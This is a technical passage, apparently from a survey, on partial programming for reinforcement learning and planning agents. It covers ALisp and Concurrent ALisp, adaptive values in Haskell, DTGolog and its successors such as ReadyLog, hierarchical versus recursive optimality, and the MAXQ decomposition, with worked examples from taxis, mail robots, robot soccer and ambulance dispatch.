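The choice of passenger is the harder of the two. A passenger who pays well may want to go to a remote corner of the grid, where the taxi must then start its next trip. The best choice therefore depends on the time, the fare and how central the taxi will be afterwards.

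### Why the stack is part of the state

When the taxi chooses a direction, its program is usually in the middle of several subroutines at once. On the way to Ann, who is at the station, the stack looks like this:

```
drive-taxi
  serve
    fetch      p = Ann
      nav      place = station      <- choose N, S, E or W
```

Each level holds the program's current position in that subroutine, along with the subroutine's parameters and local variables. The bottom level seems to contain everything that matters for the next turn, so it isn't obvious why the joint state has to include the levels above it.

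As with machines that share a subroutine, the upper lines determine where the program continues after `nav`. They can also affect which route is best. For example, the taxi might drive to the same garage either to refuel between passengers or to park for the night. A fast road that burns a lot of fuel is reasonable just before refueling, but worse if the taxi has to start the next morning on the remaining fuel.

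With the stack in the joint state, `fetch` and `deliver` can share a single `nav`, which Parr and Russell's original HAMs did not allow.

The disadvantage is a larger table of Q-values. In principle, the table needs separate entries for every combination of corner, destination and people still waiting elsewhere, although those people hardly matter to the next turn. ALisp's learning algorithms reduce the number of entries by splitting each Q-value into parts that depend on fewer variables.

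Machines and code differ mostly in notation. Bai and colleagues point out that a HAM can be written as ordinary code by making each machine a function and each choice state a call to a `Choose` routine. They wrote their robot soccer program this way because it made the HAM much more efficient to design and run. The code repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning* implements ALisp in Common Lisp, a widely used version of Lisp.

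### Controlling several things at once

Some agents have several *effectors*, parts that can act at the same time, such as two robot arms, the units in a strategy game or a dispatcher's ten taxis. A program with a single stack can't be halfway through fetching Ann with one taxi and halfway through delivering Bob with another, unless its designer writes a routine for every combination of activities. Using a separate agent for each taxi would avoid this limitation, but the agents wouldn't coordinate.

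*Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced Concurrent ALisp for such cases. Its partial programs have several *threads* that run side by side, each with its own stack. The designer can give every taxi a thread that runs the program above. The threads wait for one another at choice points and choose jointly, a rule that Bai and colleagues adopted to coordinate the keepers in robot soccer. No time passes in the environment while the threads wait.

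A joint choice prevents the taxis from competing for the same passenger. Suppose two taxis are free, and Ann's trip is worth 10 points to either of them and Bob's is worth 8. If each taxi chose for itself, both would go to Ann but only one could pick her up, for a total of 10. Choosing jointly means comparing all four combinations and sending one taxi to each passenger, for a total of 18.

In robot soccer with three keepers, the keeper with the ball might choose between passing and holding while the other two each choose between staying and moving, which makes eight joint options. If the joint choice is "pass, move, stay", the third keeper has no more choices to make, but the first chooses a teammate while the second chooses a direction, and then both choose a speed.

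Breaking the decision into stages like this keeps each joint choice small. The keeper with the ball has five possible courses of action (four kinds of pass, or holding) and each of the other two has nine, which makes 405 combinations if every detail is chosen at once. With stages, no single choice has more than 32 options.

Stages don't solve the problem for larger teams, because the number of joint options grows exponentially with the number of threads. Ten taxis that each choose one of four directions have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint options at a single step. Marthi, Russell and colleagues developed algorithms for learning and acting that can be efficient despite this growth, and applied them to a complex computer game.

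A standard technique for such problems, *variable elimination*, shows how this is possible. It works when the joint Q-value is a sum of terms that each involve only a few threads. Suppose the ten taxis are lined up along a street and each one's move matters only to its neighbors:

$$Q(u_1, \dots, u_{10}) = f_1(u_1,u_2) + f_2(u_2,u_3) + \cdots + f_9(u_9,u_{10}).$$

For each of the second taxi's four possible moves, one finds the first taxi's best move. This takes 16 combinations and leaves four numbers, which replace $f_1$. The second taxi's move is then eliminated in the same way, followed by each of the others in turn until only the last taxi remains. After nine rounds and 144 combinations, only its four options are left to compare. The result is the best of the million joint options. The method loses its advantage if every taxi's move affects every other's. If the sum leaves out a real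 interaction, the choice may also be wrong.

Concurrency also limits what a designer can infer from a program. The taxi program ensures that each taxi picks somebody up before it attempts a drop-off, whatever the other taxis do, but it doesn't prevent two taxis from entering the same junction at once. To prevent that, the designer would have to write a rule that refers to both taxis.

### Learned choices in ordinary languages

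Partial programming did not spread far beyond the researchers who developed it. Bauer, Erwig and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell*, observed that only AI experts had used it, and only on a limited number of problems. They wanted to make it a general programming technique and built it into Haskell, which has a strict type system.

Their counterpart to a choice point is an *adaptive value*, which programmers insert wherever they are unsure what to write. Its two basic operations are `value`, which returns the current best guess, and `adapt`, which revises the guess after feedback. The programmer decides what counts as feedback, such as a numerical reward or a data point that a line should fit.

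In one experiment, Bauer and colleagues wrote a sorting program that left open the choice between insertion sort and merge sort. They made the choice depend on the length of the list, with running time as the quantity to minimize. Insertion sort puts the items into place one by one, which is fast for short lists and slow for long ones. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Since the halves are lists too, the same choice comes up again at every level.

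After training on lists of up to 10,000 numbers, the program used insertion sort for lists of up to just over 300 numbers and merge sort for longer ones. On lists of 10,000, it ran 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast as versions with fixed cutoffs of 10 and 1,000, and 20 times as fast as merge sort alone.

However, the cutoff was right only for the conditions in which the program had learned it. During training, the program read the clock and updated its table at every level, and this overhead counted towards the running time. Much of the 20-fold gain therefore probably came from avoiding the overhead. Without it, the learned cutoff was a poor choice, and a very low cutoff, or perhaps none at all, was fastest. Both methods sort correctly, so learning could affect only the program's speed.

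Bauer and colleagues also prove a guarantee for programs of this kind, in which a recursive function uses one adaptive value once per call. They change the learning procedure so that it starts with the smallest cases. It tries each option there $t$ times, fixes the best one and only then moves up a level. Let $N$ be the number of situations the program distinguishes, $A$ the number of options, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest gap in expected cost between the best option and the second best. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution and

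$$t > \frac{4}{\varepsilon^{2}} \ln \frac{NA}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the program behaves optimally on all but $tNA$ inputs. The theorem also requires that the way the program reached a situation doesn't influence the costs of its options there.

The number of exceptions can be large. With 100 situations, two options, costs between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ must be at least 3,318, so the guarantee allows up to 663,600 inputs on which the program does something worse.

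In a second experiment, which left less room for improvement, the program had to adjust a standard method for minimizing a function, with only five evaluations of the function allowed. After three million training runs, its results on three test problems were at most about 0.013 better or worse than those of the usual hand-written rule, on a scale where 1 means removing the whole error. Bauer and colleagues count this as a success because the program learned to match a rule that was already close to optimal.

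These experiments measure performance and don't show whether programmers find such a language easy to use. Simpkins (2017) tested that in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*. Simpkins built AFABL ("A Friendly Adaptive Behavior Language") into Scala for programmers who know little about reinforcement learning. Participants used both AFABL and plain Scala to program a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, and then to adapt it to a world in which it also looks for a mate. Simpkins compared the code's length and complexity, the time it took to write and the rabbits' performance, and concluded that the AFABL agents were less complex, easier to write and easier to adapt.

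AFABL takes the idea of partial programming from the Berkeley work but divides an agent differently, so the study is weaker evidence about ALisp than it might seem. The rabbit has modules that run at the same time, one for finding food and one for avoiding the wolf, rather than subroutines with gaps. The programmer gives each module its own states and rewards, and the module learns its behavior from them. A separate component selects which module controls the rabbit, so that a module with rewards in the hundreds doesn't automatically take precedence over one with rewards below ten.

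Programmers in the study therefore shaped the rabbit's behavior mostly through rewards. They didn't have to specify the order of steps or rule anything out, which is the main work in ALisp. Simpkins lists writing rewards and the need for training among AFABL's remaining limitations.

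## DTGolog: filling the gaps by planning

DTGolog fills the gaps in a program by planning instead of learning. The designer specifies what each action does, how likely each outcome is and what it is worth, and an interpreter uses this description to make the choices the program leaves open. Errors in the probabilities or values can therefore lead to bad choices.

### The situation calculus

Both the description and the program use the *situation calculus*, a logical language for reasoning about actions that John McCarthy introduced in 1963 and Reiter later extended. A *situation* is a history of all the actions so far, in order. $S_0$ is the initial situation, before any action, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from adding action $a$ to the history $s$. A *fluent* is anything whose value can change from one situation to the next, such as a robot's location.

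Ferrein and Lakemeyer (2008), in *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains*, give the example of a robot that starts in office 6214 and travels to office 6215:

$$robotLoc(S_0) = 6214, \qquad robotLoc(do(goto(6215), S_0)) = 6215.$$

For each action, the designer writes a *precondition axiom* that says when the action is possible. This robot can travel to any room except the one it is already in:

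$$Poss(goto(r), s) \equiv robotLoc(s) \neq r.$$

For each fluent, the designer writes a *successor state axiom* that says how its value changes. After an action $a$, the robot is in room $y$ if $a$ was traveling to $y$, or if $a$ was some other kind of action and the robot was in $y$ already:

$$robotLoc(do(a,s)) = y \;\equiv\; a = goto(y) \;\vee\; \big(\neg \exists r\,(a = goto(r)) \wedge robotLoc(s) = y\big).$$

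Without the second half of that axiom, the designer would have to state that picking up a letter leaves the robot where it is, that waiting does too, and so on for every action and each fluent it doesn't affect. The need for all these statements is called the *frame problem*. Reiter solves it by writing one axiom for each fluent, covering everything that can change that fluent.

Since situations are histories, serving Ray and then Craig leads to a different situation from serving Craig and then Ray, even if the robot ends up in the same room with the same letters delivered. This makes it easy to give rewards that depend on when something happened. It also means the designer never has to list the possible states of the world.

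### Golog's constructs

Golog is a programming language whose basic instructions are the actions of such a description. In the notation of *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025), a Golog program $\delta$ has one of these forms:

$$\delta ::= \alpha \;\mid\; \varphi? \;\mid\; \delta_1;\delta_2 \;\mid\; \delta_1|\delta_2 \;\mid\; \pi x.\,\delta \;\mid\; \delta^*$$

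The first three are an action, a test of whether $\varphi$ is true, and a sequence. The other three are choice points. $\delta_1|\delta_2$ means "do one program or the other", $\pi x.\,\delta$ means "pick a value for $x$ and do $\delta$ with it", and $\delta^*$ means "do $\delta$ any number of times". (The $\pi$ here does not denote a policy.) Golog also has procedures, loops and conditionals. "If $\varphi$ then $\delta_1$ else $\delta_2$" is short for $(\varphi?;\delta_1)\,|\,(\neg\varphi?;\delta_2)$.

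In this notation, the open line of the mail robot's program is

$$\pi p.\,\big(\,(\neg attempted(p) \wedge mailPresent(p))?\,;\; deliverTo(p)\,\big).$$

The rule against visiting anybody twice is a test after the choice. This works only because a Golog interpreter looks ahead. To run a program, it tries to prove that some situation exists in which the program could end, then extracts the necessary actions from that situation. If a test fails after a choice, the interpreter goes back and tries another choice. In the program "(take the elevator | take the stairs); on the third floor?", it takes the stairs if the elevator goes no higher than the second floor. A test in Golog therefore constrains the choices before it, unlike an "if" in an ordinary language, which affects only what comes after.

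*Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) gives a one-line Golog program that leaves everything open, a loop that picks any action until the goal is true. Plain Golog accepts any execution that succeeds, however long or inefficient, and assumes that every action has a certain outcome. That was enough to run a museum tour-guide robot, but a mail robot's deliveries have uncertain outcomes because recipients may be out.

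### Nature's choices

DTGolog adds actions with uncertain outcomes without changing the axioms for deterministic ones. Boutilier and colleagues treat a stochastic action as a choice that "nature" makes among several deterministic actions. When their robot finishes a trip, for example, nature picks *endGoS*, which puts the robot at its destination, with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks *endGoF*, which leaves it in the hall. These two actions have their own preconditions, and only they, not the stochastic action, appear in the successor state axioms.

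The robot also has to find out which outcome occurred. The designer therefore supplies a condition for each outcome, such as "the robot is in the hall" for *endGoF*, and the robot checks these conditions with its sensors after the action. DTGolog thus meets the MDP's assumption that the agent always knows the current state.

Rewards in DTGolog belong to situations, so they can depend on the last action, on the time and on any fluent.

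### BestDo, case by case

The core of DTGolog is the definition of *BestDo*. Given a program, a situation $s$ and a horizon $h$ (the largest number of actions to look ahead), *BestDo* determines the best policy, its expected value $v$ and the probability $p$ that the agent will complete the program. The definition has one case for each construct that can begin a program. Below, $R(s)$ is the reward of the current situation, and $v'$ and $p'$ are the value and probability for the rest of the program.

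| What comes next | Policy | $v$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the horizon is 0 | end | $R(s)$ | 1 |
| A deterministic action that is possible | do it, then continue | $R(s) + v'$ | $p'$ |
| A deterministic action that is impossible | Stop | $R(s)$ | 0 |
| A stochastic action with outcomes $n_1, \dots, n_k$ | do it, sense the outcome, continue accordingly | $R(s) + \sum_i P(n_i)\,v_i$ | $\sum_i P(n_i)\,p_i$ |
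| A test that is true | continue | $v'$ | $p'$ |
| A test that is false | Stop | $R(s)$ | 0 |
| A choice between two programs | the better of the two | its $v$ | its $p$ |

*Stop* means that the agent abandons the program and waits for further instructions. Reaching the horizon counts as success, so $p$ is the probability of not failing within the horizon. The stochastic case follows Pham's *Applying DTGolog to Large-scale Domains* (2006); the original paper omits $R(s)$ from that case.

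Choosing an argument doesn't need a separate case, because picking one of five people is the same as choosing among five copies of the program, each with a different person's name filled in.

An example with invented numbers shows how these cases work together for the mail robot. A delivery to Ray is worth 30 points minus 0.2 per unit of time elapsed, and a delivery to Craig is worth 15 points minus 0.1 per unit. The first visit is at time 25 and the second at time 75. Craig is certainly in, and Ray is in with probability 0.8. Going to Ray first is worth 0.8 × 25 + 7.5 = 27.5, and going to Craig first is worth 12.5 + 0.8 × 15 = 24.5, so the interpreter chooses to visit Ray first. If the probability that Ray is in drops to 0.2, the values become 12.5 and 15.5, and the interpreter chooses to visit Craig first.

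The resulting policy is a Golog program without choice points. It consists of actions, sensing and conditionals such as "if the robot is in the hall, then ...".

### Value against success

The branch with the higher expected value isn't always the one more likely to succeed. Boutilier and colleagues choose the branch with the higher expected value unless exactly one branch is certain to fail ($p = 0$), in which case they choose the other.

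The first half of the rule makes tests work. If the interpreter evaluates a visit to somebody the robot has already tried, the test fails and $p = 0$, so that option ranks below visiting any person the robot can still serve, whatever the values are.

The second half is much weaker than one might expect. Suppose a hospital robot can fetch medicine from either of two cabinets, and the program then has it lock the cabinet and test that the cabinet is locked. Choosing the first cabinet has value 12 but success probability 0.1, because its lock works only one time in ten. Choosing the second has value 10 and success probability 1, because its lock always works. Since both branches have some chance of success, the interpreter compares only their values and chooses the first. Nine times out of ten, the test then fails and the program stops with the cabinet unlocked.

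The designer can prevent this with a 3-point penalty for an unlocked cabinet. The first branch is then worth 12 − 0.9 × 3 = 9.3, so the planner rejects it. But the cabinet now stays locked because of the reward function, and the program's own test has no effect.

A stricter rule, such as requiring the whole policy to succeed with probability at least 0.9, would be harder to implement, because the acceptable risk at one choice depends on how likely the agent is to get there and on the risks it takes elsewhere. BestDo settles each choice without that information. Boutilier and colleagues warn that some ways of weighing the two measures would break BestDo's method of working backwards from the end. Their own rule isn't quite safe either, although they say it is. For example, an action might have two equally likely outcomes. After one, the program ends successfully with 0 points. After the other,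 the agent can either collect 100 points and then certainly fail, or collect 1 point and succeed. BestDo rejects the 100 points at that choice. But the complete policy that takes them has value 50 and success probability 0.5, while the cautious policy has value 0.5 and success probability 1, so the first is better by the same rule. Applying the rule at every choice is therefore more cautious than applying it once to the whole policy.

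A DTGolog program enforces the order and choice of steps up to the point where the agent stops, so a designer can rely on it to prevent forbidden steps but not to ensure that required ones happen. For example, the mail robot never visits anybody twice as long as the description of the world is right, but it may well fail to return to the mail room.

### The office robot

Boutilier and colleagues tested DTGolog on a real mail-delivery robot with a laser range finder. Somebody in the main office loads the mail, and the recipient presses a button on the robot to confirm the delivery. If nobody presses it within a certain time, the robot marks the delivery as failed and moves on to the next person.

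For comparison, they also ran the interpreter with a program that allows any possible action at any time. In about a minute, it could search all sequences of up to seven actions, which is barely enough to serve one person. With the mail program, it found the best completion for several people:

| People | Fixed orders of delivery | Planning time | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | about 1 second | 0.94 |
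| 4 | 24 | about 9 seconds | 0.93 |
| 5 | 120 | about 6 minutes | 0.88 |

With five people, the interpreter looks about 30 actions ahead. For five people and seven locations, a standard planning method that computes a value for every state would have to cover more than 2.7 billion states. DTGolog considers only what can happen from the current situation if the robot follows the program.

Planning time still grows steeply. Going from four people to five multiplies the number of possible delivery sequences by 5 and the planning time by about 40. One reason is that the interpreter searches a tree of histories, so if two sequences lead to the same state, it plans the rest of the day twice. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and were working on more efficient algorithms.

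The program's ban on interleaved deliveries did little harm in this experiment, because a search only seven actions deep could hardly have planned a round with several letters anyway. With a better planner, the same ban could noticeably reduce performance.

The probability of success falls as more people are added, probably because each extra trip is another chance for something to go wrong. With five people, the robot has a 12% chance of abandoning its program partway through.

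### Planning while acting

The original interpreter plans the entire program before the robot moves. This is wasteful if the second half of a long program has little to do with the first. It also rules out steps such as "measure the battery voltage, then decide", because the interpreter can't create a branch for every possible voltage.

Soutchanski, in *An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter* (2001), therefore had the robot alternate between planning and acting. The interpreter computes a policy, the robot carries out the first action and senses the result, and the interpreter plans again with the rest of the program. Sensor readings are added to the history and override what the robot expected. In one example, a robot sets off from (0,0) to (2,3), but after stopping it measures its position as (4,4). Somebody must have moved it, and the interpreter continues from the measured position.

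Soutchanski also introduced two operators that limit how far the interpreter looks ahead. In Pham's notation, $limit(\delta_1);\delta_2$ means that the agent plans and carries out $\delta_1$ without considering $\delta_2$. This operator made real-time planning possible on an office robot.

This has a side effect on tests. In ordinary Golog, a test constrains the choices before it because the interpreter can go back and change them. After $limit(\delta_1)$, the robot has already acted, and Soutchanski's interpreter is designed to block going back past a real action. In a program such as "limit(choose a route); battery above 20%?", the test can only detect a bad choice of route, not prevent it. A designer who adds the operator for speed may therefore disable a safeguard without editing the test.

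### ReadyLog and robot soccer

Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer, in *On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog for Unpredictable Domains* (2004), found this approach too slow for robot soccer. It replans after every action and can't plan beyond the next sensing step. A soccer robot has to update its estimate of its position every few tens of milliseconds, so it could hardly plan ahead at all.

In ReadyLog ("real-time dynamic Golog"), *active* sensing, such as a robot taxi asking a customer for the destination, belongs in the program. *Passive* sensing, such as keeping track of where the taxi is, runs in the background, and during planning a simple model of how things move replaces it. The operator *solve* uses this model to plan a few actions ahead, and the robot then carries out the entire policy.

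The model will often be wrong, and the original DTGolog doesn't recheck the program's conditions when the robot carries out a policy. Suppose the program contains the instruction "if the ball is reachable, intercept it". The interpreter finds the condition true while planning and puts only "intercept" into the policy. By the time the robot reaches that step, an opponent may be in the way, and the robot will do something its program doesn't allow in that situation. ReadyLog therefore copies each condition into the policy, along with its truth value during planning. If the truth value has changed when the robot reaches that point, or if the next action has become impossible, the robot drops the policy and plans again.

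Abandoning the plan is sensible in soccer, where a blocked interception makes the rest of it pointless. It would be riskier for a robot carrying something hot, so a designer would have to include a safe way of stopping in the program.

The team used ReadyLog on 70-kilogram robots at the 2003 world championships and the 2004 German Open. The goalkeeper ran without ReadyLog so that it could react faster. Among the other players, only the one best placed to reach the ball planned, looking four actions ahead. Its program let it shoot, dribble with or without shooting afterwards, or turn to one of four angles and push the ball to where a teammate could get it. To evaluate a pass, the planner also had to predict what the teammate would do. In one scene, it rated a direct shot at 9,250, dribbling and shooting at 9,403, and the pass at 14,922.

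Planning took 0.09 seconds on average when the player didn't have the ball and 0.54 seconds when it did, with a maximum of 2.1 seconds. At the world championships, the team scored 13 goals, missed the final round by one goal and finished 10th out of 24. Nobody ran the same robots without planning, so it's hard to say how much ReadyLog contributed to the result. The reward function was crude and used only the ball's speed and its position relative to the goal. The team hoped to replace such hand-made rewards through learning.

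An opponent can take the ball in two seconds, so the Aachen group looked for ways to save time. It first tried options, whose policies it computed in advance. This made planning exponentially faster, but it required a list of all the states in the subtask, which the situation calculus was supposed to avoid. Ferrein and Lakemeyer instead store the planner's whole search tree with the numbers left blank. When the subtask comes up, the robot fills in the current values and saves the result for next time. In simulated soccer, this reduced the average time from 0.1 to 0.08 seconds. Looking up a saved result took 0.01 seconds, the smallest time they could measure.

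ReadyLog also controlled a tour guide in a bank and characters in the computer game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. The game's built-in opponents knew everything that happened on the map, while the ReadyLog characters knew only what they could see. The ReadyLog characters were still competitive, especially in capture the flag.

### Dispatching ambulances

The largest test of DTGolog was a simulation of the London Ambulance Service, whose failed attempt to computerize its dispatching is a standard case in software engineering. In *Decision Making in Uncertain Real-World Domains Using DT-Golog*, Soutchanski, Pham and Mylopoulos (2006) modeled the service and used DTGolog to compare designs for a dispatcher, each consisting of a program and a reward function.

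In Pham's thesis, one program assigns ambulances one at a time, while another can look two steps ahead and pick the best pair of ambulances for two emergencies. The simple reward function is the probability that an ambulance arrives within 11 minutes, judged by distance alone. The full one also accounts for crews getting tired after several trips in a row and driving more slowly in unfamiliar regions. A fifth design imitates the manual system, which never sends an ambulance outside its home region and prefers those waiting at their base. The table shows the percentage of ambulances that took longer than 11 minutes.

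| Average seconds between calls | Manual rules | One step, simple reward | One step, full reward | Two steps, simple reward | Two steps, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 63 | 61 | 80 | 49 |
| 75 | 54 | 63 | 30 | 78 | 25 |
| 90 | 40 | 42 | 11 | 44 | 11 |
| 120 | 33 | 36 | 9 | 40 | 7 |
| 150 | 30 | 35 | 7 | 33 | 6 |

The reward function mattered far more than the program. With calls every 75 seconds, switching from the simple to the full reward cut late arrivals from 63% to 30% for the one-step program. Looking two steps ahead lowered this only to 25%. That further drop could be due to chance, since each figure is an average of five runs and the runs varied a lot at this call rate.

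With the simple reward, looking further ahead gave worse results at every call rate except the lowest. Pham relates this to *look-ahead pathology*, the known effect where searching deeper with a wrong estimate of value produces worse decisions.

The manual rules show how a restriction can help when the reward function is incomplete. They keep drivers in regions the drivers know, and they outperform the one-step program with the simple reward except at the highest call rate, one call every 60 seconds. At that rate they do worse, presumably because sending a slow ambulance from elsewhere is better than making the patient wait for a local one. These results come from a simulator whose creators also wrote the designs, so the percentages are weak evidence about real ambulances, though the comparisons between designs are more informative.

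### When the agent can't see everything

DTGolog assumes that sensing reveals exactly what happened. Rens (2010), in *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture*, drops this assumption. The planner works with a list of possible situations and their probabilities instead of a single current situation. In an example with four positions in a row, the agent starts with a 95% probability of being in the second, 4% of being in the first and 1% of being in the last. Every action and observation changes these probabilities.

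The list also gets longer, because each possible situation can develop in several ways. Rens tried dropping situations below a certain probability, keeping only the most likely few, and merging histories that lead to the same state. The first two methods save time by ignoring unlikely possibilities, which is questionable if the program is meant to prevent rare accidents.

Other researchers turned to planners outside Golog for speed. Claßen, Röger and colleagues observed in *PLATAS* (2011) that Golog's search can't compete with modern planning software, so they worked on using such software for the parts of a program that are pure planning problems. In *Continual Planning in Golog* (2016), Hofmann, Niemueller and colleagues let the designer put placeholder actions into a program. A planner expands these actions into detailed steps while the robot is already carrying out the program.

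### Strategies that must succeed

Recent research on Golog has mostly moved from average reward to guaranteed success. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, divide actions into those of the agent and those of the environment. In their example of a robot that serves coffee, customers can order at any time, even several in a row before the robot can react, and the robot may drop a cup. The designer writes both a program and a goal for the entire course of events, such as that the robot never enters the kitchen with a full tray and eventually serves everyone. The method treats the problem as a game against the environment and looks for a policy that completes the program and meets the goal whatever the environment does.

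*Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lesperance and Mancanelli, 2026) also treats the environment as an opponent. Any strategy its procedure finds is certain to work, but the procedure can miss a strategy that exists, because no algorithm can solve the problem in general. A designer who knows something about how the environment behaves can describe that behavior in a second Golog program, which limits what the opponent may do.

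The general problem is hard because the situation calculus can describe an unlimited number of objects. In *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) restrict the calculus to a fixed list of facts that are each true or false. Under this restriction, their method finds a strategy whenever one exists. In their example, a robot has to put every block on the table, but the environment may stack one again after every second block. The robot still succeeds because every two moves leave at least one more block on the table.

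This work also explains why programs make planning easier. From a Golog program, the planner can build a graph whose size is polynomial in the length of the program. If the designer instead expressed the same requirements as a logical formula about the course of events, the planner would in the worst case have to build an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Experiments confirmed the advantage of using programs.

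None of these three methods uses probabilities or rewards, so given the two medicine cabinets, they would always choose the one that locks. In the mail robot example, if Ray's being in depends on the environment, no strategy can guarantee that he gets the letter. The designer then has to either accept a program that counts an attempt as success or go back to maximizing an average. For DTGolog programs, a designer can still check some properties automatically. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), such verification is decidable as long as the rules for how fluents change don't depend on each other in a circle.

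## What counts as the best completion

Two learners can fill the gaps of the same program differently even if both know the environment perfectly and maximize the same reward. One may judge a choice by everything that follows from it, while the other counts only what happens before the current subroutine ends. Researchers therefore distinguish three standards for the best behavior:

- A policy is *globally optimal* if no policy of any kind earns more reward in the environment. The program plays no part in this standard.
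- A completion $\pi$ is *hierarchically optimal* if no other completion of the program earns more. Formally, $V^{\pi}(\omega) \geq V^{\pi'}(\omega)$ for every joint state $\omega$ and every completion $\pi'$, where $V$ is the total reward expected from $\omega$ onwards.
- A completion is *recursively optimal* if the choices within each subroutine earn the most reward up to the moment that subroutine exits, given the choices made in the subroutines it calls. Rewards after the exit don't count.

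Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then walk to a goal, and it loses 1 point for every step. Its program calls a subroutine `leave-room`, which lets the robot choose a door and a route to it, and then a second subroutine that walks to the goal. One door is 3 steps away, and the goal is another 10 steps from there. The other door is 4 steps away, but the goal is only 2 steps from it.

A recursively optimal robot leaves by the near door, because that door is 3 steps away and the far door is 4, and it needs 13 steps in all to reach the goal. A hierarchically optimal robot leaves by the far door and needs 6. If the robot could also reach the goal in 5 steps by climbing out of a window, the globally optimal policy would take that route, even though the program only lets the robot walk through doors.

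The three standards always rank in this order, although they can coincide. The robot loses 1 step because the designer ruled out the window, perhaps for a good reason. It loses the other 7 because of how the learner makes the open choices, and this loss gives the designer no additional restriction on the robot's behavior.

Parr and Russell's theorem guarantees hierarchical optimality for HAMs, and ALisp aims for it too. DTGolog's interpreter also judges a choice by the rest of the program, up to its horizon. Soutchanski's *limit* operator removes this lookahead, so a robot that plans `limit(leave-room)` takes the near door without considering the second half of its program.

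Recursive optimality doesn't always determine what the agent will do. If both doors were 3 steps away, either would be the best way to leave the room, but the whole task would take 13 steps through one and 5 through the other. Dietterich makes the result unique by breaking ties in a fixed order, so the agent may take the worse door.

Even a hierarchically optimal agent usually has to finish each subroutine it starts, although a slip may meanwhile have made another option better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what this commitment costs in a small grid world where every step costs 1 point. They kept the policies inside the subtasks fixed and optimized the policy that selects among them, once for an agent that finishes each subtask and once for an agent that selects again at every step. Then they ran both policies in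 both ways:

| | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent selects at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy optimized for finishing | −12 | −11 |
| Policy optimized for selecting at every step | −14 | −8 |

If a program requires the agent to finish each subtask it starts, the best possible result is −12. An agent can gain the remaining 4 points only by breaking off subtasks, much as Parr's agent did when it jumped between machine states. The −14 result matters in practice because a designer gets it by training an agent that may switch subtasks and then requiring it to finish them.

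### Three parts of a Q-value

The recursively optimal robot's mistake becomes visible when one divides the rewards that follow a choice into three periods. Let the agent choose $u$ in joint state $\omega$. The activity $u$, which may be a single action or a whole subroutine, ends at time $T_1$. The subroutine that contains the choice point ends at some later time $T_2$. Every reward falls before $T_1$, between $T_1$ and $T_2$, or after $T_2$, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Without discounting, therefore,

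$$Q(\omega,u) = \underbrace{E\Big[\sum_{t<T_1} r_t\Big]}_{Q_r(\omega,u)} + \underbrace{E\Big[\sum_{T_1\le t<T_2} r_t\Big]}_{Q_c(\omega,u)} + \underbrace{E\Big[\sum_{t\ge T_2} r_t\Big]}_{Q_e(\omega,u)} .$$

$Q_r$ is the reward during the chosen activity, $Q_c$ is the reward from the end of that activity until the subroutine ends, and $Q_e$ is the *exit value*, the reward expected after the subroutine ends. Andre and Russell introduced this three-part version for ALisp in 2002.

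At its first step, the robot in the room can head for either door. If it then carries on to the same door, the parts are:

| First step | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | $Q_r + Q_c$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the near door | −1 | −2 | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Towards the far door | −1 | −3 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

A recursively optimal learner compares the numbers in the second-to-last column and a hierarchically optimal one those in the last.

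Exit values are hard to learn, however. $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ cover only what happens inside one subroutine and often depend on just a few variables. $Q_e$ covers the entire future, so in a large problem it tends to depend on nearly every variable. Marthi and colleagues note that a learner that ignores exit values may behave badly, while one that includes them may need far more experience.

### MAXQ and the missing exit value

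MAXQ takes the first way out. For each subtask $i$, state $s$ and activity $a$, it stores a *completion value* $C(i,s,a)$, the reward expected between the end of $a$ and the end of $i$. The value of choosing $a$ is then

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a),$$

where $V(a,s)$ is the reward earned while $a$ runs. These two terms are $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, and there is no third.

In Dietterich's taxi example, the taxi is one square south of a passenger whose destination is 7 moves from the pickup point. Each action loses 1 point and a delivery gains 20. The move north loses 1 point and completes the navigation, so the navigation subtask has a completion value of 0. Picking up the passenger loses another point and completes the Get subtask. Completing the rest of the task is worth 20 − 8 = 12. These add up to the correct total, −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. MAXQ can therefore represent the value of the whole plan,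 including what happens after the navigation, but it doesn't use the later terms when it learns which way to drive.

If those terms matter, the programmer has to supply a substitute. A MAXQ subtask can have a *pseudo-reward*, a number that the learner adds when the subtask ends in a particular state. The learner uses it only to choose within the subtask and doesn't count it as real reward. With pseudo-rewards of −10 at the near door and −2 at the far one, the robot compares −13 with −6 and takes the far door. But these pseudo-rewards are the exit values themselves, so the programmer has to know part of the solution in advance. In his experiments, Dietterich mostly used cruder pseudo-rewards, with 0 for any acceptable ending and a large penalty such as −100 for any other.

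Dean and Lin published a method in 1995 that improves the guesses automatically. It solves each subtask with the current guesses, computes what the exits are worth under the resulting policy, and repeats with the new values. If both doors start at 0, the first round sends the robot through the near door. The near door then turns out to be worth −10 and the far door −2, so the second round sends the robot through the far door. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal solution, but the repetition can make it take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

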